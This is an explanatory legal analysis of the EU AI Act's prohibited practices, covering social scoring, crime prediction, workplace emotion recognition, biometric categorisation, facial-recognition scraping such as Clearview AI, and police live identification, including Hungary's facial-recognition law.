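Point (c) applies if an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to worse treatment. It covers only treatment that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

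The European Commission interprets most of these terms broadly. Social behaviour includes paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules, and a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Treatment can count as worse even if it causes no damage, as when someone is singled out for an extra fraud inspection. A camera system that watches people in a refugee camp for weeks to predict who will abscond meets the time condition, but a one-off rating in a single context normally does not.

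The ban can apply even if an official weighs the score alongside other facts, provided the score plays a sufficiently important role in the resulting treatment. It can also apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. Here the European Commission draws on *SCHUFA* (2023), an EU Court of Justice ruling about a German credit agency. The agency used the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person was to repay a loan. The Court held that this was profiling, and that such a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR even when a different company takes the final decision. The ruling did not concern the AI Act and does not make credit scoring a prohibited practice, but it weakens an agency's defence that it only supplies the score.

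A lender may score applicants on their income, expenses and debts, but the European Commission considers it prohibited social scoring if a credit agency uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide who gets a home loan. Lenders can usually tell the two apart because the Consumer Credit Directive limits them to relevant financial information and forbids them to take data from social networks. Insurers may raise a driver's premium in proportion to the risk when a device in the car records speeding, but they may not use unrelated spending data from a bank to price life insurance.

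Deciding what is "unrelated" is harder where no law lists the permitted data. Point (c) compares the social context in which the data arose with the one in which the treatment takes place. A strong correlation with fraud changes neither context, so a developer cannot show that a variable is related to fraud by its predictive power alone. The European Commission also considers what people would reasonably expect. It wants providers and deployers to demonstrate that their data are relevant and the treatment proportionate, although Article 5 does not expressly put the burden of proof on them.

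Point (c) has no list of exceptions, but Recital 31 protects lawful evaluation for a specific purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* therefore places credit scoring, insurance risk scoring and fraud detection outside the ban if they use relevant data and proportionate safeguards. A firm relying on the recital thus still has to answer much the same questions as under point (c) itself. Passengers' ratings of a driver are normally outside the ban because they only add up human opinions. Scores for companies are also outside it, unless they actually rate people, such as all of a firm's employees.

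### Crime prediction and the word "solely"

Point (d) bans AI that assesses the risk of a person committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. *Recital 42*, on the European Commission's website, bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. It lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car among the traits that cannot support a prediction on their own.

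The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. An officer merely approving the AI's score does not meet this condition.

A system can also fall outside "solely" without meeting the exception if it relies on other elements, but the European Commission requires these to be "real, substantial and meaningful" so that a police force cannot escape the ban by adding a token variable. Point (d) bans a system that rates people as terrorism risks from their age, nationality, address, car and marital status. It does not cover officers using a system that combines crime maps with number-plate records to investigate two people who have verifiably discussed buying weapons on the dark web. The Commission thinks the ban likely applies to a tool that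 marks children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score. That score is an additional input, but it is not based on anything the child has done.

Three kinds of prediction generally fall outside point (d):

- **Places.** Police may map where burglaries are likely and send patrols there. If they then use a neighbourhood's score to rate someone who lives in it, the system is profiling that person.
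- **Companies.** A customs authority may assess whether a company is likely to commit fraud, but a sole trader is still a natural person, and the ban can apply to them.
- **Administrative offences.** Petty traffic offences and tax irregularities are outside the ban. The label in national law does not settle the matter, because courts also consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. A heavy tax penalty could therefore count as criminal.

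Private firms can also breach point (d). The European Commission applies it to firms that predict crimes on behalf of the police or under a legal duty, such as banks that must screen customers for money laundering. A bank does not breach the ban if it uses the data that anti-money-laundering law specifies and has people check the results. The Commission also exempts firms that assess customers in the ordinary course of business to protect their own interests. Article 5 does not contain this exemption, so a shop that rates named customers as likely thieves cannot be sure it is exempt.

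### One fraud-risk tool under both tests

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. The national ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in 2017, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The European Commission uses a similar case as an example of social scoring. In that example, an AI system uses low income, dual nationality and social behaviour to sort parents into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence". Officials then inspect the files, stop payments, demand the money back and refuse normal repayment plans.

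Suppose that a benefits authority now builds a tool to find criminal fraud, and changes what goes into it.

| Inputs and consequence | Social scoring, (c) | Crime prediction, (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Income and childcare records; staff request documents | No breach | Depends on what the records show |
| Income records and dual nationality; payments stop | Probable breach | Probable breach |
| Income records and internet use; extra inspection | Probable breach | Probable breach |
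| A forged invoice and relevant records; an investigator decides | No breach | No breach |
| A forged invoice, but the score also uses nationality and internet use | Probable breach | Probably no breach |

Income records are relevant to childcare benefits, so they normally satisfy point (c). How the authority uses them still matters, because it can use income to calculate what a family is owed or treat low income as a sign of dishonesty. Point (d) must be considered separately, since a system can profile people from relevant data. If the records show that a parent claimed for more hours than the nursery provided, the authority has a verifiable fact to investigate, but if they show only that the parent resembles people who committed fraud in the past, the prediction may rest solely on profiling.

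The use of nationality and internet use makes a breach of point (c) likely because neither has an apparent connection with whether a family received the right amount. Under point (d), they add to the profiling without providing evidence of a crime. The forged invoice changes the result under point (d), provided that a person assesses it and the AI only supports that assessment. The social scoring problem under point (c) remains if the tool still treats foreign parents more harshly. Even a tool that uses only relevant data could breach point (c), since ruinous repayment demands for a small mistake could be disproportionate.

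If the authority wants only to correct overpayments, the tool predicts administrative irregularities, so point (d) generally does not apply. The European Commission accepts this even if the checks happen to reveal information about crimes. Point (c) still applies in full, so it is the more important ban for most public bodies that look for fraud.

The tool's status outside Article 5 depends on who uses it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even if a case handler makes the decision, because a flag can delay or stop payments. But a tax authority's tool for administrative checks is not in the high-risk category for law enforcement. Unless it breaches point (c), a similar model can face strict requirements in a benefits office but few under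 the AI Act in a tax office.

Courts stopped some systems under other laws before the AI Act. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a separate government fraud-detection tool, was unlawful. Poland abandoned a system for profiling unemployed people after a court found it unconstitutional.

### How much predictive policing remains lawful

Opponents of predictive policing object that "solely" lets police avoid point (d) by adding one more input. The added input must be substantial, which prevents the most obvious evasions, but the objection is still reasonable for people with a criminal record, because a past conviction may be relevant but is not evidence of a new crime. Under the European Commission's 2026 draft, a prison system that predicts reoffending from past convictions, violence in custody and socio-economic data is high-risk but not prohibited. The Commission reasons that the conviction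 is a verifiable fact linking the person to criminal activity. It also allows a tool that searches for suspects in a missing-child case by analysing the movements and past offences of registered sex offenders nearby.

The draft also gives the example of a system that monitors online posts and flags users for possible extremist affiliation based on their language, posting patterns and contacts. This example is harder to reconcile with the ban. The European Commission explains why the system is not social scoring but not why it would fall outside point (d), even though the system predicts behaviour and the Commission mentions no prior suspicion. A police force could argue that affiliation is not itself an offence, but that argument would be weaker if officers used the flags to predict terrorist crimes.

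Neither the ban nor the high-risk rules for law enforcement cover predictions about places, as long as they do not profile individuals. The best-known European systems make this kind of prediction. The European Commission names the Dutch police system CAS and Precobs, used in Germany and Switzerland, both of which forecast where crimes may occur. It cites a 2018 handbook, which cannot show whether either system was still running in 2026. The Commission also mentions OxRec, a tool that the Dutch probation service has used to predict violent reoffending. Point (d) would probably not prohibit OxRec, because it assesses people who have already been convicted.

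The argument for regulating these tools instead of banning them is that police have limited staff and some predictions protect people. The European Commission gives the example of software that estimates the risk of further domestic violence from police reports and previous incidents. A system that underestimates the danger may leave a victim without protection, so testing and human oversight are valuable. This argument is strongest where police already have evidence about a particular situation, but the ban is also least likely to apply there. For tools that rate people without such evidence, the Commission warns that historical crime data may perpetuate bias.

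### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Point (f) bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Recital 44* page gives the Act's reasons, starting with doubts about the science. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always express an emotion the same way. The recital lists the main shortcomings as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. For instance, a system might mistake concentration for anger, or work less well on people unlike those in its training data. Employees and students are also poorly placed to refuse. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that scholars had raised both concerns.

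The European Commission interprets the ban on emotion recognition as covering intentions as well as emotions, but not physical states such as pain or fatigue. Software may count how often a newsreader smiles, but it may not infer that a shop assistant is unhappy because they aren't smiling. The ban applies in the workplace, including job interviews, vehicles and video calls, and protects contractors and volunteers as well as employees. It also applies in education, including admissions tests. It covers a language app that reads emotions if a school requires students to use it, but not if someone chooses to use it at home.

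A call centre may not analyse its employees' voices for anger, but it may analyse customers' voices, for example to help staff deal with an angry caller. However, a call contains both voices, so a system meant for customers may also analyse employees. The Commission accepts that cameras meant to detect aggression in a football crowd will sometimes capture security staff, provided that the deployer takes precautions and the staff suffer no disadvantage. A call centre would struggle to argue that analysing its employees' voices is similarly incidental if it could analyse the customer's side alone.

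The European Commission would also let a call centre read its employees' emotions for personal training if the results never reach managers or HR and do not affect anyone's job. Point (f) has no exception for training, so an employer that does this is relying on a non-binding interpretation.

The ban covers the analysis of voices but not of text. Point (f) does not mention biometric data, but the Commission reads that condition into it from the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The ban therefore applies to an employer that analyses a call recording for tone of voice, but not to one that runs sentiment analysis on the transcript. The rhythm of someone's typing also counts as biometric data, but the words they type do not. *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, by the US privacy group EPIC, points out that emotion recognition can use text, audio or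 video for the same purpose. Excluding text makes some sense if the ban is a response to doubts about reading faces and voices. It does little about the imbalance of power, because a manager who learns from a transcript that an employee is angry can use that knowledge in the same way.

The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices and tools that help autistic, blind or deaf people. It does not cover software for detecting burnout or depression among staff, even though these are health problems. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may measure stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals but may not use the data to judge their performance. The European Commission rejects general monitoring of stress at work but, in its 2026 draft, accepts monitoring police officers' stress for occupational health and safety.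 The two positions are compatible only if the police system responds to a specific danger, and employers in less hazardous jobs should not treat the example as general permission.

### Emotion recognition at borders and in policing

The ban on emotion recognition does not cover systems used on travellers or suspects. The European Commission's 2026 draft classifies border lie detectors that analyse voices or facial movements as high-risk, along with police body cameras that infer anger from someone's posture and face. A system that ranks migrants by general trustworthiness may still be banned as social scoring, and one that predicts "criminal intent" from a traveller's gaze may breach point (d).

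Marda and Jakubowska, of the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, argue that emotion recognition at borders rests on pseudo-science and is incompatible with human rights. Caso's *In the name of security (against science)* (2025) calls the Act's approach a reversal of the precautionary principle, because legislators doubted the science but banned the technology only in narrow settings. iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested automated lie detection for travellers, has also been difficult to scrutinise. In September 2023 the Court of Justice refused access to documents about it to protect commercial interests, according to Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition*.

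The Genetic Literacy Project's *EU poised to crack down on AI ‘emotion recognition’ capability, fearing abuse* (2023) argued that most critics were misguided and ignored the technology's potential benefits. A stronger argument for the high-risk category is that providers must show that their systems are accurate and deployers must supervise them. If emotions cannot be read reliably, a border lie detector should fail those requirements, and strict enforcement would have much the same effect as a ban.

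That case has two weaknesses. The high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027, and the European Commission warns that officers may rely too heavily on such a system even when they make the final decision. The critics are also right that the Act is inconsistent. It is no easier to read emotions from faces at a passport desk than in an office, and an asylum seeker usually has less power to object than an employee.

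### Inferring race, beliefs or sexual orientation

Point (g) bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, political opinions, religion, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The list is closed, so it does not cover systems that estimate age or gender. In its 2026 draft, the European Commission treats systems that infer health or ethnic origin as high-risk rather than prohibited. The line between race and ethnic origin will be hard to apply to software that analyses faces, and a provider could try to escape the ban by renaming its categories.

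A system can breach point (g) even if it does not work. The European Commission gives the example of software that claims to detect race from a voice or religion from a face. Sorting people by skin colour alone is not prohibited, since it records a visible feature without inferring race. The ban also does not cover sorting people by headscarves or crosses, even to infer their religion, because clothing and accessories are not biometric data.

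The definition of biometric categorisation excludes a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. A shopping site may analyse customers' faces to let them try on glasses virtually, and a social network may do so to apply photo filters. But the network may not infer users' sexual orientation from their photos to choose advertisements, because it can show advertisements without doing so.

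Point (g) also allows the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A developer may need to label faces by race to check that its training data represent everyone fairly, and police may sort images of child abuse by features such as scars or hand shape to identify victims and suspects. The exception also includes the phrase "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The European Commission treats this as part of the exception for datasets, but a police force could argue that it permits other uses, such as sorting people on live camera footage. A court would have good reason to reject that reading, because it would exempt police from most of the ban.

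## Facial recognition: scraped databases and live identification by police

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a template, a set of numbers describing the face's features, and compares it with the templates in a database. Article 5 limits how anyone may build such a database (point (e)) and how police may use one to identify people in public as they pass a camera (point (h)).

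### Which scraping the ban covers

Point (e) bans AI tools that build or enlarge a facial recognition database by "untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. Scraping means collecting material automatically, for example with a bot that goes through social media profiles. The European Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner because it takes in every face it finds. Scraping is still untargeted if the tool obeys websites' opt-out signals. People who post their own photographs do not thereby consent to appearing in a face database.

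A tool that searches for one fugitive, or for victims whom traffickers advertise online, is targeted and falls outside the ban. A company cannot avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until it has collected everyone. The Commission also treats reverse image search as targeted, since the system receives one photograph and looks for matches. That reasoning applies to a tool that starts searching when it receives the photograph, but not to a service that has already indexed millions of faces to return results quickly.

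A facial recognition database is any collection organised so that a computer can quickly match a face against it. It can be temporary or stored in several places, and it can also serve purposes other than recognising people. The ban covers expanding a database, so a firm that started one years ago may not add to it by untargeted scraping.

Collecting faces to train a model falls outside point (e) if nobody uses them to identify anyone. An example is scraping portraits to build a generator of fictitious faces. The ban protects people's ability to remain anonymous, and such a generator does not reveal who a stranger is. But the European Commission considers it enough that a database can be used for recognition, so a developer that keeps the portraits in searchable form, with names or source links, risks falling under the ban. The GDPR applies to the collection in any case.

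### Clearview AI

The best-known database of this kind belongs to Clearview AI, an American company. According to the Austrian privacy group noyb, Clearview claims to have collected more than 60 billion photos from the internet. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and receives other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. Clearview promotes the service mainly to police.

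The French, Greek, Italian and Dutch data protection authorities fined Clearview a total of about €100 million under the GDPR. The Dutch fine was €30.5 million, and JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024) explains that Clearview could not appeal because it had not objected to the decision. In April 2025, the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found that Clearview had paid none of the fines. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) notes that Clearview's executives could be held personally liable and face prison.

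It is less clear whether point (e) applies to a police force that searches Clearview's database. The European Commission leaves databases built before the ban to data protection law, as long as nobody expands them through AI scraping, and it treats identification as a matter for other rules. But Clearview's database seems to have kept growing. The Dutch authority put it at over 30 billion images in September 2024, and the company claimed about twice that a year later. Point (e) also bans the "use" of systems that expand such databases, so a regulator could argue that anyone who searches a growing database is using a banned system. The Commission's narrower reading is more likely to prevail, because searching a database does not involve scraping.

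Other laws may still forbid the search. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* argues that police searches of Clearview breach the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police, because they have no basis in law and are neither necessary nor proportionate.

Clearview could also dispute that the AI Act applies to it. In 2021 it said it had never had a contract with an EU customer, according to IAPP's *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI*. The GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the Union, but monitoring alone does not bring a company under the AI Act.

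### What counts as live identification

Point (h) bans the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with three exceptions. Identification is remote if people take no active part in it, as when they walk under a ceiling camera in a metro station rather than present their face at a ticket gate. An airport gate that compares a traveller with their own passport is also outside the ban, because it only verifies the traveller's claimed identity. Systems that recognise people by their voice or walk can also fall under the ban.

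Identification is real-time if the system captures and compares the data without significant delay. The Act does not define a significant delay in minutes, but the European Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the data was captured. Screening visitors as they enter a concert is real-time identification, but running the recording through the system afterwards to find out who started a fight is not.

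A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, whoever owns it and even if entry requires a ticket. This includes shops, stadiums, trains and parks, but not prisons, border checkpoints, workplaces with badge entry or websites.

Law enforcement means preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting crimes, carrying out criminal penalties, and protecting public security. The ban covers the police and anyone acting on their behalf. A shopping centre that uses live facial recognition for its own purposes to spot shoplifters is outside point (h), but it breaches point (h) if the police have given it that task. Data protection law may still stop the private use, as happened when the regulator intervened at a Dutch supermarket.

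### The three exceptions

Under *Article 5*, police may use live identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of these objectives:

1. A targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing persons.
2. Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable.
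3. Locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence, if the maximum penalty in that member state is at least four years in prison.

Annex II has sixteen entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery, drug trafficking and environmental crime. Burglary is not listed, so police may not scan passers-by for a burglar, even with a good description and a search limited to one neighbourhood and one weekend.

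Police must also be looking for someone in particular. The European Commission gives the example of a festival where officers compare everyone at the entrances with a list of wanted people, in the hope of catching some of them. This is prohibited even if the list includes suspected drug traffickers. Searching for one trafficker may be lawful if the police have his photograph and reason to believe he will attend. Police do not always need to know a name. If they learn that a terrorist group plans to attack a certain place, they may compare people there with a database of the group's members.

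### The procedure

Police may rely on the exceptions only if their member state has already passed a law that permits live identification and specifies the objectives and offences it covers. This applies even when they are searching for a kidnapped child. The member state must notify the Commission of the rules within 30 days of adopting them.

Next, the police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. It covers the system, its accuracy, its database and everyone the system will affect, including passers-by. The police must also register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. In an emergency they may register it afterwards, but Article 5(2) has no such exception for the assessment.

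Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The European Commission doubts that a prosecutor who supervises the investigation is independent enough. The court or authority must have objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must limit it to the time, area and people strictly required. If the police cannot wait, they may start the search first but must request authorisation within 24 hours.

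After each use, the police must notify the market surveillance authority and the national data protection authority. If they started without authorisation because the case was urgent, and authorisation is then refused, they must immediately stop and delete all the data and results. Article 5(3) contains no exception to this, although the Commission suggests that a trustee could keep the data while the police challenge the refusal. Both authorities report every year to the Commission, which publishes annual reports based on their figures, without sensitive operational details.

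Even when a search is authorised, police may not arrest someone on a match alone, because no decision with an adverse legal effect may be based solely on the system's output. The high-risk rules will normally also require two competent people to confirm each match separately, but that requirement has been postponed to December 2027.

### What false matches mean for proportionality

Suppose that police scan 40,000 faces at a railway station in search of one man, and that the software wrongly matches one person in 1,000. The search would produce about 40 false alerts (40,000 × 0.001). Even if the man is there and the software recognises him, only about one alert in 41 would be correct. The figures here and in the table are invented.

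| Faces scanned | False-match rate | People sought | False alerts | Correct alerts, if one person sought is present and recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 40 | 1 in 41 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 6 |
| 40,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 1 in 5 |
| 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 per comparison | 10 | About 400 | About 1 in 400 |

The search is still useful, since it narrows 40,000 faces to 41. Whether it is necessary depends on the alternatives, such as posting officers with a photograph at the exits. Whether it is proportionate depends on whether the stakes justify placing about 40 innocent people under suspicion and scanning the faces of thousands more. A court could reasonably accept 40 brief identity checks to stop a bombing expected that afternoon, but refuse them for a drug dealer who might pass through sometime that week.

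The table also shows why the limits on place and people matter. Scanning one entrance instead of the whole station cuts the false alerts from 40 to 5. Adding nine names to the list while still scanning the whole station raises them from 40 to about 400. Police can reduce false alerts by setting the software to require a closer match, but it is then more likely to miss the man they want.

### National laws and the opt-outs

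It is unclear how many member states had passed laws using the exceptions by December 2026. The European Commission has promised to publish the laws on a website, but receiving a law does not mean that it considers the law compliant. A state that misses the 30-day deadline may be unable to rely on its law in court. States may permit live identification for only one of the three objectives, or not at all.

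Ireland and Denmark also have opt-outs from some of these rules, though not from the ban on scraping. Recital 40 exempts Ireland from point (h), the procedure in Article 5(2) to (6) and the special conditions for recorded footage, but only where Ireland is not bound by the underlying EU rules on police or judicial cooperation. Recital 41 exempts Denmark from the same provisions for police and criminal justice work. Where an opt-out applies, people must rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

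### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

Hungary's parliament passed a much broader law on 18 March 2025, within 24 hours and without public consultation. It required police to ban assemblies such as Pride marches for showing homosexuality or gender reassignment to minors. People who attended a banned assembly risked a fine of up to €500, according to the legal journal eucrim. The amendments also extended facial recognition to all petty-offence proceedings, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) pointed out.

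Attending a banned march is not serious enough to qualify for an exception. It is not listed in Annex II, and it carries a fine of €500, far below the threshold of four years in prison. Hungary could argue that a petty offence is not a crime, so the police are not engaged in law enforcement. Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, reply that Hungary's own law places these proceedings under the Law Enforcement Directive, and that the label in national law does not decide whether an offence is criminal. Their argument is convincing, since states could otherwise escape the ban by reclassifying minor crimes.

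It is harder to establish whether the matches are made in real time. According to Simon and colleagues, police send a still image to a national system, which compares it with pictures from identity cards, passports and driving licences. The system returns the five closest matches, and the police decide which of them may be the suspect. Using still images does not take this outside the ban, because officers with a direct connection to the system could identify a marcher who is still in the street. However, Simon and colleagues based their account partly on their reading of the law, and they had asked the police to confirm how the system works in practice. Hungary's law breaches the AI Act to the extent that it authorises such immediate searches. Point (h) does not apply if the police wait until the march is over before searching.

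Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that a Commission spokesperson said legality would depend on whether police used real-time or retrospective matching. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Euronews that Hungary would be "the first big test". In September 2025 three rights groups called for infringement proceedings, according to ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025). There is no sign that the Commission opened any over the facial recognition rules.

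Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 despite a police ban, and organisers estimated that 350,000 to 400,000 people attended. It remains unclear whether police used live facial recognition there. Viktor Orbán lost power in spring 2026, and on 21 April the EU Court of Justice ruled that the child protection provision behind the assembly ban breached EU law. Prosecutors dropped charges against the mayor of Budapest and the organiser of Pécs Pride because of the ruling (Czene, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, 2026). Police allowed the 2026 Budapest march, although the assembly ban was still in force.

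The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, said in June that the government was ready to amend the assembly law if professional or civil groups thought it necessary, according to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026). On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the "propaganda" rules from the child protection law, as Bayer reported in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026). The assembly ban refers back to those rules, so it may now have little effect. Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) mentions no change to the separate power to use facial recognition for petty offences. Unless parliament has repealed that power, it still covers people suspected of offences as minor as jaywalking.

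### Identification from recorded footage

Police may run the same footage through the same software after a significant delay without breaching point (h), but the Act classifies this use as high-risk. When police search for a suspect or a convicted person, Article 26(10) requires them to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, for example to name a robber filmed by a shop's camera. The article also forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat of one or a missing person.

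These conditions are also postponed to December 2027. Until then, the main EU limit is the Law Enforcement Directive, which allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

In one of the European Commission's examples, police identify the organiser of an unannounced protest by comparing CCTV images with photographs on social media. Article 5 does not prohibit this retrospective search, although a live one would be unlawful because the offence carries at most six months in prison. The Commission still questions whether the retrospective search is strictly necessary under data protection law. It based the example on *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights found the use of facial recognition against a peaceful protester disproportionate.

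### Whether the exceptions hollow out the ban

Civil society groups object that a ban with these limits does little to protect anonymity in public. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025) announced a petition for a full ban on face recognition in public spaces. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* warns that near real-time identification deters people from exercising their civic freedoms, and that inaction by the Commission would embolden other governments. The deterrent effect does not depend much on speed, because someone deciding whether to join a march has little reason to care if the police will take two minutes or two days to identify them.

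The groups can also note that point (h) bans only use, so police may install the cameras even outside places of worship, doctors' offices and gay bars, as one of the European Commission's examples confirms. A later government would then only need to change or ignore the rules to use the cameras for live identification.

Governments and police defend the exceptions by citing their duty to protect life. A live search may be the only way to find a kidnapped child before the kidnapper leaves the city, or to follow an attacker who flees a Christmas market by train. One reason to regulate recorded footage less strictly is that officers act on a live match within minutes and have little chance to check it, while investigators working from a recording have time to look for an alibi.

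The critics' case is much stronger against the rules on recorded footage, especially of demonstrations, than against the exceptions for live searches, which exclude most ordinary crime and require authorisation for each use. The delay before police search recorded footage makes mistakes easier to correct, but the marchers still lose their anonymity. Member states can partly address this themselves, since Article 5(5) allows stricter national laws on remote biometric identification. A state could, for example, require a court's approval before police identify anyone from footage of a protest, but still let them use the software freely in a murder investigation.
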